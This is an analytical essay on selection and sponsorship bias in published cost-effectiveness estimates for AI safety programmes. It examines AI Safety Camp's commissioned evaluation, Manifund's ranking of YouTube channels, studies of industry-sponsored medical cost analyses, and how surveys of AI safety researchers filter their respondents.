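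Independent checks on the funders have also lapsed for now. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the organisation approached eight potential evaluators in 2026 and found only one available and ready for assessment, a Longview fund that deals with nuclear weapons. This is poor evidence of secrecy, because both funds it had recommended were closing, and the Transformative AI Fund, which did not yet have a track record, has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027.

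### Leaving out the weak candidates

Some people who advise donors say that they omit organisations they think badly of. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants in three rounds. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes dozens of organisations and sorts them by how confident he is that they are a good choice. He gives his full opinion of every organisation on the list, but one is "silently not listed" if he thinks it would be a poor use of extra money even within its own area, or if he expects that his full opinion would not help it on balance.

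The rule excludes the bottom of the scale, so even his lowest rating is, in his words, "still high praise". Donors who averaged his opinions would get a figure only for organisations he likes, and they could not tell from it how many he looked at and disliked.

Stating the rule makes it much less misleading, because a reader can allow for it. But the reader still can't tell why a particular organisation is missing, because Mowshowitz also leaves out organisations that asked him to, that he had not heard of, or that he lacked the time to investigate. The post was already very long, so he set a higher bar for new entries than the year before. He had also given training programmes low priority during the 2025 round because he expected other people to favour them. He writes that he knows how Bayesian evidence works, meaning that absence from his list carries some information, but he does not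 intend it as criticism.

Nuño Sempere faced a harder version of this choice when he looked into what had become of the recipients of Long-Term Future Fund grants from 2018 and 2019. Many were individuals, and some had produced nothing he could find. He published only some of his evaluations, picking ones less likely than average to cause trouble.

Sempere's reasons were mostly about fairness. A researcher whose project failed might already feel bad about it, and a negative review could make other people treat them worse. Most such researchers had probably taken a risk in good faith. His evaluations were also speculative, and a mistake could do the researcher serious harm. Sempere acknowledged that readers would learn less about how such grants turn out and would have fewer chances to correct him. He thought it was generally fair to criticise public figures and organisations openly.

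Another user pointed out that publishing selectively can be crueller than publishing everything. Someone who receives a harsh review alongside nineteen other people stands out less, whereas the same review published alone looks like an attack.

### Critics who fear the consequences

In December 2021 the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous method and relied too heavily on one school of thought, which they called the techno-utopian approach. *Democratising Risk*, their forum post about the paper, describes how colleagues had received the drafts. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical.

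Many reviewers were helpful, but some, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication. According to Cremer and Kemp, these reviewers did so largely because they feared offending funders, and they said in private that any criticism of the movement's central figures could cost a researcher future grants. Other people thanked the pair for writing what they would not have dared to write themselves. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

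Several funders replied in the same discussion. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said it pained him to hear what had happened and invited anyone seeking funding for in-depth criticism to contact him. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and that discouraging such work could do real harm. The head of EA Funds said the organisation was also interested in funding critiques.

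These replies are good evidence about what the funders intended, but weaker evidence about whether researchers keep quiet. A researcher who wrongly expects to lose a grant will still withhold a critical draft. One commenter in the thread stayed anonymous because, they said, open disagreement would probably end any chance of a job or grant from organisations in the movement.

A user called Rubi thought the paper had met resistance because it was poorly argued. Rubi wrote that it covered too much and ignored obvious counterarguments, such as the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Rubi also asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant in practice, and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. Cremer and Kemp replied that they aimed to list open questions, not settle them, and that nobody demanded such thoroughness from the papers they were criticising.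 Other users pointed out that it is hard for a funder to tell poor work from work whose conclusions it dislikes.

Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of the movement, later turned out to have helped write the paper. Some forum users thought this made the reviewers' hostility easier to understand, and that readers should have known this when judging the original account. Others thought that pressure not to publish the paper was equally wrong whoever wrote it.

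The episode is fairly weak evidence about risk-reduction estimates. The paper was not an estimate, it was published, and the post does not report that any funder withdrew money. The episode does show that some people in the field believed criticism was dangerous, which could plausibly affect estimates as well. Asking for more examples doesn't help much, because there will be few whether fear keeps criticism unpublished or the fear is rare.

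### Are there good reasons to withhold?

Harm to individuals is the most persuasive reason, but it justifies withholding names more than withholding results. A fund that graded 40 grants could publish the grades without names, and a donor could still see how often its grants fail. This works less well for small batches, where people in the field could guess who received the one bad grade. Anonymity also matters less for an organisation that asks the public for money, since its donors have a fair claim to know what evaluators think of it.

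Weak evidence is a good reason to withhold unfavourable estimates only if it is also treated as a reason to withhold favourable ones. Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has argued that public criticism should face a high burden of proof. *Response to criticism* (2017) quotes his reason: false but memorable criticism has destroyed organisations. The post expresses doubt that this is a good policy, but accepts that Todd does not oppose criticism as such and would prefer critics to approach an organisation privately first.

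Todd's concern is reasonable, and the errors Sempere admits in his own evaluations support it. But a higher standard for unfavourable results distorts the public record even when every evaluator applies it in good faith. Suppose an evaluator has looked at 100 programmes, half good and half poor, and has solid evidence about 15 of each. Publishing only the solid results gives 15 good and 15 poor, which matches the true split. Publishing all the favourable results but only the solid unfavourable ones gives 50 good and 15 poor, so 77% of the published results are favourable. Mistaken praise also does damage, by drawing money away from better programmes, but that damage is less visible than an organisation closing after mistaken criticism.

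Confidentiality also keeps some work private. In *Our process for publishing grant pages*, Open Philanthropy gave examples of grants it kept off its website. Some grantees lived in countries whose governments had targeted people running charitable projects. Others worked on contentious political issues, where publicity could help their opponents prepare. These reasons apply whether a project's estimate is good or bad, so they don't necessarily favour the publication of favourable estimates, but they hide some kinds of work more than others. Modellers already tend to avoid political work, and confidentiality makes it even harder to compare with research or training.

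Unfavourable assessments have still appeared in public. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. He thought that its arguments, if people accepted them, would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. He was claiming net harm, although he did not put a number on it, and none of the thirteen public estimates shows net harm. Open Philanthropy, which he later led, also published reservations about MIRI's research. The Center for AI Safety published its low score for the Atlas Fellowship, and 80,000 Hours keeps a public page of its own mistakes.

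None of these critics depended financially on the organisation they criticised, except 80,000 Hours, which was criticising itself. We would expect this if financial dependence keeps other people quiet, but there are too few cases to establish that. They do show that publishing a harsh view of a well-known AI safety group need not end a career, at least for someone who already runs a respected evaluator.

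### What silence implies about a programme

When a donor finds no estimate for a programme, the likelihood that somebody made one and withheld it depends on how many programmes evaluators have examined.

Suppose evaluators examine 100 programmes, half of them good, and publish 80% of their results on good programmes and 20% on poor ones. They publish 40 results on good programmes and 10 on poor ones. That leaves 10 good programmes and 40 poor ones with no public estimate, so a programme without one has only a 20% chance of being good.

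Now suppose they examine only 30% of each group, or 15 good programmes and 15 poor ones, and publish 12 good results and 3 poor ones. That leaves 38 good and 47 poor programmes without a published result, so the chance that one of these is good is 38/85, or about 45%. Most of them have no published result because nobody examined them.

In general, let g be the share of programmes that are good, e the share that evaluators examine, and a and b the publication probabilities for good and poor results. Then

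chance that a silent programme is good = g(1 − ea) ÷ [g(1 − ea) + (1 − g)(1 − eb)]

The next table keeps g at one half and adds a second case, in which evaluators publish a tenth as much of everything.

| Share of programmes examined | Publish 80% of good results, 20% of poor | Publish 8% of good results, 2% of poor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 48% |
| 30% | 45% | 50% |
| 10% | 48% | 50% |

The published average is equally distorted in both columns, but the absence of a published estimate is much weaker evidence against a programme in the right-hand column. It counts against a programme only if a favourable estimate would probably have been published.

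A donor should read very little into a missing estimate from a large funder that publishes almost none of its estimates, favourable or not. The right-hand column applies here, even though the funder may have examined nearly every established AI safety programme, as in the top row. A missing entry in Mowshowitz's list can mean more if the donor knows that he investigated the organisation and that it works in an area he favours, but outsiders usually know neither.

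The calculation assumes that evaluators are equally likely to examine good and poor programmes. If they examine 40% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones, which is still 30% overall, the chance that a programme with no published estimate is good falls from 45% to 41%. If they instead tend to examine programmes that already look doubtful, that chance rises.

Sempere made a similar argument about grants. He expected most failed projects to fail without any public account and a large share of successful ones to get a post, so finding nothing about a project should lower one's opinion of it. Another user agreed, but thought a reviewer should still report a single missing result as unknown, because the recipient might have fallen ill or taken another job. If nothing could be found about seven grants out of ten, that user would take this as strong evidence that most of the seven had not worked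 out.

At the 80% and 20% rates, and assuming grants are independent, a fund whose grants succeed half the time would still have seven or more silent grants in a batch of ten about 17% of the time, so ten grants are too few to judge a fund harshly. Chance would be a very poor explanation for 70 silent grants out of 100, because such a fund would have 70 or more only about once in 25,000 batches.

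## Estimates written to raise money

An organisation that needs donations has a reason to finish and publish an estimate. Several of the public estimates, including the 2009 figure for lives saved per dollar, came from people with a stake in the work they assess. These people can favour a programme without writing anything false, because many of the choices in a risk-reduction estimate have more than one defensible option.

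A hypothetical training course costs $200,000 and teaches 100 students. Afterwards, 40 of them take a job related to AI safety. Ten of the 40 think they would not have done so without the course, and five of those ten are still in the field two years later. The organisers can truthfully report a cost of $5,000 per job, $20,000 per career change or $40,000 per lasting career change. The first figure doesn't account for students who would have taken such a job anyway, and the second relies on students' guesses about what they would otherwise have done.

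The organisers also choose what to compare the course with. A cost of $20,000 looks low next to a researcher's annual salary and high next to a free online course. If their model gives a range of $10,000 to $80,000, they can choose to quote only part of it.

Organisers can also wait for a good year before they publish. Suppose the true rate of career change is 8% and they run four courses of 100 students each. The best of the four will show a rate of nearly 11% on average, through chance alone. Organisers who publish only that result will overstate the effect by about a third, even though they counted correctly. If each of five such choices improves the result by 30%, the final figure is 3.7 times too favourable.

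### A camp short of money

AI Safety Camp puts people who are mostly new to the field into small teams, which work part-time on a research project for a few months. By the end of 2023 it had run eight editions for about 250 participants and had almost no money left. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX, and after that cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, the organisers froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded money back. In its appeal for a tenth edition, AI Safety Camp said it had also frozen a year's salary for three staff. One organiser had to leave, and the other two, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen (who writes as Remmelt), ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

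Around this time they commissioned the Arb Research evaluation for $10,000 from separate funds. Holton and Yagudin (2024) published the results on 23 January in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*. The next day, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) asked for donations in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. They reported a preliminary result that the camp creates one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000.

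Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin disclosed who had commissioned the work. In a note marked as a later edit, they added that Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft. The camp also counted the founding of Arb among its achievements. Leech, who co-founded Arb, was one of the survey respondents who credited the camp with bringing them into the field, so part of the success Arb measured was his own career.

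### What each new researcher cost

Holton and Yagudin focused on one outcome, the number of people who became AI safety researchers because of the camp. They did not judge the quality of anyone's research because they considered that too difficult. They assumed that more research is good, that the camp does no harm, and that established researchers gain nothing from attending. The last assumption made the camp look worse.

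Their first source was a survey that 24 people answered, about 10% of all participants. Four of the 24, or 16.7%, thought the camp had been pivotal in their move into alignment research, although the assessment elsewhere gives the number as five. Eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Because people with strong opinions may be more likely to answer, Holton and Yagudin also calculated the share assuming the camp had been pivotal for none of the non-respondents, which gives 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

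For their second source, Arb's team looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting work that grew out of their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed careers. Holton and Yagudin considered this the most reasonable figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that a future camp would lead 5% to 10% of participants to change careers.

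The cost per new researcher is the budget divided by the number of participants times the share converted. With 100 participants and the two budgets that Arb used, the results are:

| Share converted | Where it comes from | Cost at $60,000 | Cost at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | Survey respondents | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| 10% | Top of Arb's range | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 7.9% | Career tracking | $7,600 | $38,000 |
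| 5% | Bottom of Arb's range | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | Survey, if no non-respondent converted | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The last row is almost certainly too pessimistic. The eight people found by tracking all came from just three camps, and they alone make up 3.2% of the 249 participants. But because eight is a small number, sampling error around 8 out of 101 gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%, which is wider than Arb's range. That interval doesn't account for doubt about whether the eight owed their careers to the camp.

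In the 5% and 10% rows, Arb's assessment gives an optimistic cost of $6,000, a pessimistic cost of $60,000 and two "middle" estimates. Arb's summary mentions only the middle pair, which Remmelt and Linsefors repeated in their appeal, so they did not choose the most flattering figure. The full range and the middle range have the same geometric midpoint, about $19,000. But the highest cost is ten times the lowest in the full range and only 2.5 times the lowest in the appeal, so donors saw a much more precise estimate than Arb's calculation supports.

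The middle estimates also pair the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one. This would make sense if a better-funded camp converted more people, which is plausible given the camp's plans. The cheaper version paid two organisers for four months and offered teams no continuing support, while the more expensive one added a third organiser and $185,000 in stipends. But Arb did not measure whether extra money raises the conversion rate. At Arb's preferred rate of 7.9%, the two budgets give estimates of $7,600 and $38,000, both outside the range quoted to donors.

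Some of the details made the camp look more expensive. Its larger budget, $313,000 in full, allowed for about 125 team members rather than 100, which would lower the $38,000 to about $32,000. A more serious problem for donors is that none of Arb's four costs applies to the minimal camp that might run if the appeal raised only the $28,000 it sought as a minimum. With that sum, the organisers thought they might help project leaders for the first ten weeks or so and then leave them to continue alone.

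### Who gets the credit?

The tracking method assumes that someone who had no AI research experience before the camp and later publishes would not have entered the field without it. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged the weakness in this assumption, since the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety.

Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. One commenter on the assessment, jacquesthibs, described going from the camp to the research group EleutherAI, then to an introductory course, two rounds of the training programme MATS and a grant for independent research. If each organisation counted this person as a researcher it had created, the combined total would be far too high. Ryan Kidd of MATS recommended judging each programme by how well it performs its own stage of training. Linsefors rejected the idea of fixed stages, because people join the camp at many points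 in their careers.

Other participants would have entered the field anyway, but later. Ariel Gil, whose camp project became an organisation called the AI Standards Lab, guessed that finding a full-time job in the field would have taken at least a year longer without the camp. Counting such people as new researchers would exaggerate the camp's effect, since a gain of one year is worth much less than a whole career, but leaving them out would understate it.

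Arb had no comparable figures for MATS, so it compared the camp with Long-Term Future Fund grants that paid people to learn AI safety skills. These cost an average of $53,000 a year. Arb generously assumed that every grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field. The camp still looked cheaper at $12,000 to $30,000, but would have looked slightly more expensive at the pessimistic estimate of $60,000.

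Holton revised another comparison within hours. A reader had pointed him to the Center for AI Safety's models, which use quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). Holton assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and produce ten QARYs, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million, about twice the centre's figure for paying a talented scientist. Joel Becker objected that Holton had ignored the centre's lower weight for engineers and its time discount, under which even an endless career is worth only five years of work done today. Holton recalculated and got about 75 QARYs. He added that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve this, bringing it close to the centre's figure for funding a doctoral student. Together, these changes reduced the estimate by a factor of nearly nine, and none of them drew on new evidence about the camp.

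### Objections to the commissioned evaluation

Thomas Kwa, commenting on the appeal, objected that the camp had commissioned its own assessment. Kwa also thought counting researchers was the wrong measure if a few people produce most of the valuable work, and noted that only two of the papers the camp listed were from 2022 or later. Kwa put the chance that funders had turned the camp down for a good reason at over 30%, and asked whether anyone had written the case against it.

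Linsefors answered that most of the camp's value lies in training, so papers written during the projects are a poor measure of it. She agreed that the most successful alumni matter a lot, and had asked Arb to interview them for a second report. Remmelt accepted that the conflict of interest was a valid concern and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", even though Leech had stepped back and given the work to Holton, who had no connection with the camp.

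Linsefors also wrote that the organisers had wanted the evaluation largely to test their own beliefs, and that she would not have wanted Arb to hide a bad result. Another commenter doubted that good intentions were enough, because an evaluator who has talked to people and taken their money will usually feel some debt to them, and has future clients to think about even if this client never pays again. Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus who had given the camp €5,000, agreed that an independently commissioned report would be better evidence, but asked who would have commissioned it.

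That is a fair question in a field with so few evaluators, though there is no evidence that the organisers pressured Arb. But an appeal can be selective even when the evaluations it quotes are honest. If Arb had found a cost of $200,000 per researcher and published it with the organisers' full support, the organisers would have had little reason to quote it when they asked for money the next day. Donors who read only appeals would still see a favourable sample of estimates.

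Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, raised a more specific objection. He thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp, but almost none of the project leaders for a later camp excited him, and he considered them markedly weaker than those of previous years. He therefore did not want to predict the later camp's value from the record of past camps, as Arb's report seemed to do. Jan Kulveit similarly argued that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one programme. Leech replied that the main estimates used only the online camps, and accepted that these estimates probably don't generalise.

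Habryka gave no number for his judgement, and others disagreed with it. After a brief look, Bushnaq thought the new projects seemed no worse than those in the camp he had attended. But most donors would probably never have learned why the fund refused a grant if the appeal had not started an argument. A fundraising estimate can help make unfavourable information public, provided that the people who have it read the appeal and are willing to answer.

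### Manifund's ranking of YouTube channels

Manifund made a broader comparison the following year. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, ranked channels by the amount of useful attention they get for each dollar. They started with video because view counts are much easier to obtain than evidence about policy work or research. Their formula is:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

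Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for viewers with more influence or useful skills. Fidelity is how well a video conveys something important, with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, set at 1. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and is how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants people to hear.

Abramovitch and Chen then divided by cost. They counted the creators' unpaid time at its market value, whereas Arb had counted only the camp's budget and not its participants' unpaid hours. They also subtracted each channel's advertising and sponsorship income from its cost. They put the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*'s costs at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, so subtracting the revenue cuts its cost to $250,000 and triples its score.

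Good channels achieved about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the global average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and paying YouTube to promote existing videos would buy about 8. These comparisons favour the channels because the 10 and 8 are not adjusted for quality, while Abramovitch gave every channel's audience a weight of at least 2, and Miles's audience a weight of 12.

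Manifund had a stake in the answer. Chen introduced the version in Manifund's newsletter by writing that videos on AI safety were among its most popular projects, and that Manifund might do more of this work, for example by running a fellowship for creators at a venue called Mox. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, where most of the debate took place, does not include that introduction.

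The ranking was not simple favouritism, however. Michaël Trazzi got one of the lowest scores despite having a Manifund grant to make short videos. His TikTok clips scored 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He replied that the ranking had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of about ten and should have counted only the four weeks covered by the grant, at a cost of $8,000 rather than $24,000. With his corrections, the score was 389.

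Abramovitch rejected the change to the cost because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, and leaving out unpaid weeks would let creators improve their scores by not paying themselves. At $2,000 a week, 13 weeks cost $26,000. With Trazzi's viewing figures, that gives about 120 minutes per dollar, so the disagreement about unpaid time accounts for a factor of about three. Most of the remaining gap comes from the viewing data.

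Miles disputed his own figures too. Abramovitch had assumed $1 million in costs over ten years and 31.6 million minutes watched. Miles thought he had received only about $300,000 and that people had watched 121 to 144 million minutes, counting his videos for another channel, Computerphile. Together, these changes would multiply his score by 12.5 to 14.8. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of unpaid work. Changing only the minutes would still raise the score about fourfold.

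Asking creators to correct the data improves it but can also introduce a selection effect, because creators have more reason to report errors that hurt them than errors that help them. Abramovitch found that they generally wanted him to use methods that improved their numbers. But the channel Rational Animations confirmed that it had spent about $4.4 million, more than he had estimated, which lowered its score. Trazzi also pointed out an error that favoured another channel, whose podcast seemed to have about 1 million views, not 17 million.

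### Disagreements about the weights

Better data would not resolve the argument over quality. Multiplying the three weights gave 0.2 for Trazzi's YouTube channel, 0.1 for his TikTok clips and 12 for Miles's videos. Trazzi found this hard to accept because one of his most-watched YouTube videos was an interview with Miles. He proposed 2.7 for the channel and 2 for the clips. Neel Nanda thought 0.2 was unreasonably low for the channel but doubted that TikTok viewers absorb as much as Trazzi had assumed. Trazzi then halved his figure for the clips to 1, still ten times the original.

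He also gave his YouTube channel the maximum score for alignment, reasoning that his videos convey the message he wants to convey. That reading is consistent with the formula, but under it any creator who fills in the weights will score well on alignment. Abramovitch and Chen invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own values.

Jeff Kaufman questioned the use of minutes watched as the metric, arguing that this choice led almost directly to the poor result for short videos. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Abramovitch thought value rises slightly more slowly than viewing time. He would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. If those options were equally good, a minute of the long video would be worth 56% to 67% of a minute of the short one.

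Michael Dickens ranked the same channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, against 36 for the next channel. The clips came fifth on a combination of views and minutes.

Trazzi proposed an alternative in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, published a few days after the ranking. He argued that if the aim is to make people act, an evaluator should multiply views by the share of viewers who act. A video by the channel Siliconversations asked viewers to email their political representatives and led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. Manifund's ranking did not include the channel, which Trazzi thought should come first. He also proposed a bonus for original work, which would not have helped his recent clips because most were extracts from other people's interviews.

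Counting emails is closer to measuring a real effect than counting minutes, but it favours videos made to produce emails. A technical interview that eventually persuades one engineer to change careers would score zero. Each of these measures is defensible, so someone who wants to fund a particular kind of video can usually find a measure that favours it.

### From a ranking to a pitch

Mox later advertised the kind of fellowship that Chen had mentioned, which would bring together 20 new creators for three months of paid, full-time work. The pitch describes video as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage" and states that each dollar invested yields about 120 viewer minutes.

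The figure seems to come from the unadjusted part of Manifund's analysis. Leaving out the disputed quality weights is reasonable, and it gives a lower number than the 150 to 300 that good channels achieved. Applying the number to beginners is a bigger problem. Abramovitch and Chen examined channels that people could already name, so their sample mostly left out creators who tried and failed to find an audience. They also measured the average return on past spending, and warned that funders should care about the return on the next dollar.

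Suppose one fellow in five reaches 120 minutes per dollar and the other four reach 12. The fellowship would then average about 34 minutes per dollar. This would still be about four times as good as paying YouTube to promote existing videos, so the fellowship might be worth funding, but the advertised figure would be about three and a half times the real average.

Even the established channels were an uncertain guide to future results. AI in Context, one of the channels the pitch used as a model, had made only one major video when Manifund ranked it. Chana Messinger, who worked on the channel, welcomed the analysis but warned that people should expect later videos to do less well. The pitch omits Abramovitch's warning that his results should not cause large shifts in funding.

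### Other appeals from 2025 and 2026

Some organisations respond to a ranking by calculating their own score. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public through newspapers and other media, commented on Manifund's analysis with his own estimate of 254 minutes per dollar, not adjusted for quality. He relied mostly on circulation figures, which count everyone a newspaper might reach, including people who never open the article, and he acknowledged that the result might be too high. He also reported that in the observatory's surveys, an average of 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing its media work. This is better evidence of an effect than minutes alone, but the estimated total of 1.8 million people persuaded also depends on how many ordinary readers saw the articles.

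Other organisations report outputs and participants' satisfaction. ARENA, a London programme that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, judged its autumn 2025 course "highly successful" by four criteria of its own, including speeding up participants' move into AI safety. The 27 participants rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10. Funders may read an impact report like this as evidence, even if it wasn't written to raise money, but they can learn little from enjoyment ratings about what participants would have done without the course.

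AI Safety Camp survived 2024 and raised $65,500 through Manifund for its tenth edition, though nobody can tell how much its estimate of cost per researcher helped. The camp then stopped featuring that estimate. In its 2025 appeal, it cited 43 jobs taken by alumni, ten organisations they had founded and $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. It also quoted praise from alumni and from Zvi Mowshowitz, who had recommended it to donors. In its 2026 appeal, the camp reused Mowshowitz's praise, linked to a list of outputs and offered matched donations.

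These counts include no estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The list of jobs even includes positions at OpenAI, which the organisers openly described as net negative. The grants are an ambiguous measure of success, because they show that other funders liked the projects but also cost those funders money.

In some ways the 2024 estimate was more useful to donors than a list of jobs, because readers could identify its assumptions, change the conversion rate and argue about the result. An estimate that readers can criticise this way is also riskier for an organisation to publish, although there is no evidence that this is why the camp changed its approach.

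### Sponsored studies in medicine

AI safety has too few estimates to measure the average effect of a sponsor's interest, but health economics has thousands. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) analysed 8,192 published studies from a registry. These studies compare a treatment's extra cost with the extra health it produces, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY equals one year in full health. Of the 8,192 studies, 2,437 had funding from companies that make drugs, medical devices or biotechnology products.

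Health systems often judge a treatment by whether its cost per QALY falls below some threshold. Xie and Zhou calculated the odds of meeting each threshold, meaning the number of studies that met it divided by the number that did not. They compared sponsored studies with the rest, adjusting for the disease, the type of treatment and the study's design.

| Threshold per QALY | Odds ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
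|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.06 | 1.82 to 2.33 |
| $100,000 | 2.95 | 2.52 to 3.44 |
| $150,000 | 3.34 | 2.80 to 3.99 |

Before adjustment, 78.1% of sponsored results were below $50,000, compared with 65.4% of the others. That made a favourable result about 1.2 times as likely with sponsorship, not twice as likely, as the odds ratio of 2.06 might suggest. The relative gap was larger among unfavourable results. Only 7.3% of sponsored results exceeded $150,000 or showed the treatment to be both more expensive and less effective than the alternative, compared with 19.2% of the rest.

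Among the 5,877 studies in which the new treatment worked better and cost more, the cost per QALY was 33% lower in those sponsored by industry (confidence interval 26% to 40%). A dollar therefore appears to buy about 50% more health when a company pays for the analysis.

The comparison cannot show how this happens, because the registry contains only published studies. Suppose honest analyses of three drugs would find costs of $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000 per QALY, an average of $60,000. A company could lower the published average to $40,000 either by choosing assumptions that reduce each result by a third or by leaving the results unchanged and not publishing the $100,000 one. Companies may also prefer to sponsor studies of products that really are good value.

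Xie and Zhou found signs of both favourable assumptions and non-publication. The gap was significant in studies that relied on economic models, but not in those that used patients' costs and outcomes from a clinical trial. Analysts choose more of the assumptions in a model, so this fits the idea that sponsors favour helpful ones. But trial registration also makes unfavourable results harder to hide, so non-publication could produce the same pattern. About 70% of all published results were below $50,000 and only about 20% were above $100,000, which Xie and Zhou regard as evidence that unfavourable results often stay unpublished. They could not check whether sponsors had chosen weak treatments for comparison, because the registry does not record whether a comparator was appropriate.

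Research on cholesterol-lowering statins makes it harder to believe that companies get favourable results simply because they sponsor studies of good products. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a systematic review, found that every company-sponsored study reached a favourable conclusion about the sponsor's drug, including in comparisons with competing statins. Rival drugs cannot all be the better buy in the same circumstances, although each could be for different patients or at different prices.

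Charities differ from drug companies in ways that could make the bias smaller. They have no shareholders, and many of their staff would presumably change jobs if they thought their programme was useless. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* compared 150 analyses of cancer care, 106 of them sponsored by nonprofits, and found that conclusions about cost differed between the two groups. Industry-sponsored studies were also 2.56 times as likely to compare only costs, a method that treats the health outcomes as equal. But nonprofits that pay for research on cancer treatment do not usually have a product to sell, so a charity that evaluates its own programme to attract donations is more like the drug company than like them.

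Other differences suggest that the bias could be larger in AI safety. Health economists have a standard unit, official guidelines and, in some countries, public agencies that check a company's analysis before paying for its drug. AI safety organisations choose their own units, and most donors have no one to check the work. Nearly all of these organisations' estimates resemble the model-based studies, where Xie and Zhou found the bias, because no trial can measure a reduction in extinction risk. A training programme could still admit applicants at random and measure whether the course changes their careers, which would at least replace the guess about what they would have done without it.

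The medical evidence is therefore a good reason to expect commissioned and self-written estimates to be too favourable on average, but a poor basis for deciding how much to correct them. If the camp's $38,000 per researcher were a third too low, the corrected cost would be about $57,000. Switching between the two survey-based conversion rates in Arb's data changes the cost from $18,000 to $187,000.

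## Who answers surveys of AI safety researchers

A model that takes its probability of catastrophe from a survey of AI safety researchers relies on views that have been filtered five times. People choose whether to enter the field, organisers choose whom to invite, and invitees choose whether to reply. Respondents then choose which questions to answer, and some don't let the organisers publish what they wrote.

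### Entering the field

The first filter is who enters the field. It operates years before anyone writes a questionnaire, so even a perfect response rate can't remove it. Suppose 1,000 people finish a degree in machine learning. Half of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and half at 20%, for an average of 11%. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second go into AI safety, the field gains 5 people who think the risk is low and 50 who think it is high. If all 55 answer a survey, their average estimate will be about 18%. The covariance identity still applies, with p as the chance of joining the field.

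*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. The filter would produce this pattern, but so would learning about AI safety if it makes people more worried. Views also differ by specialism. In a survey from 2012 to 2014, philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

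A survey at Harvard helps a little to separate concern from knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveying an audience before and after a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of the book, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him. Before the event, the 89 people who completed both questionnaires gave an average risk estimate of 50.5%. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% to a similar question in 2023, although the Harvard version also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

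Familiarity with the arguments was not significantly related to the estimates people arrived with, so in this audience the decision to attend seems to have mattered more than prior knowledge. But newcomers who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably not typical of newcomers in general.

A survey of AI safety researchers can't separate what they have learned in the field from what they already believed when they joined it. This doesn't show that they are wrong, and someone who has studied a danger for years may know more about it than people who have ignored it.

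### Getting an invitation

Survey organisers often start with people they know. In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and other programmes for the effective altruism movement, sent questions to 54 AI safety experts and got 19 replies. CEA advised readers to treat the averages as the views of experts its experienced staff know well. Most respondents thought that engaging with effective altruism improves people's safety work, but CEA warned that its staff are less likely to know experts who think the opposite.

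A survey can have a high response rate and still not represent the wider group. Before the Meta Coordination Forum, a 2023 meeting for people who help run the effective altruism movement, 41 of the 45 people who received a questionnaire completed it. On average, they wanted 47% of the movement's resources to go towards reducing existential risk from AI. The four missing replies could not have changed that average much. The organisers warned that it represented the people who had accepted an invitation to the forum, not the movement or its leaders.

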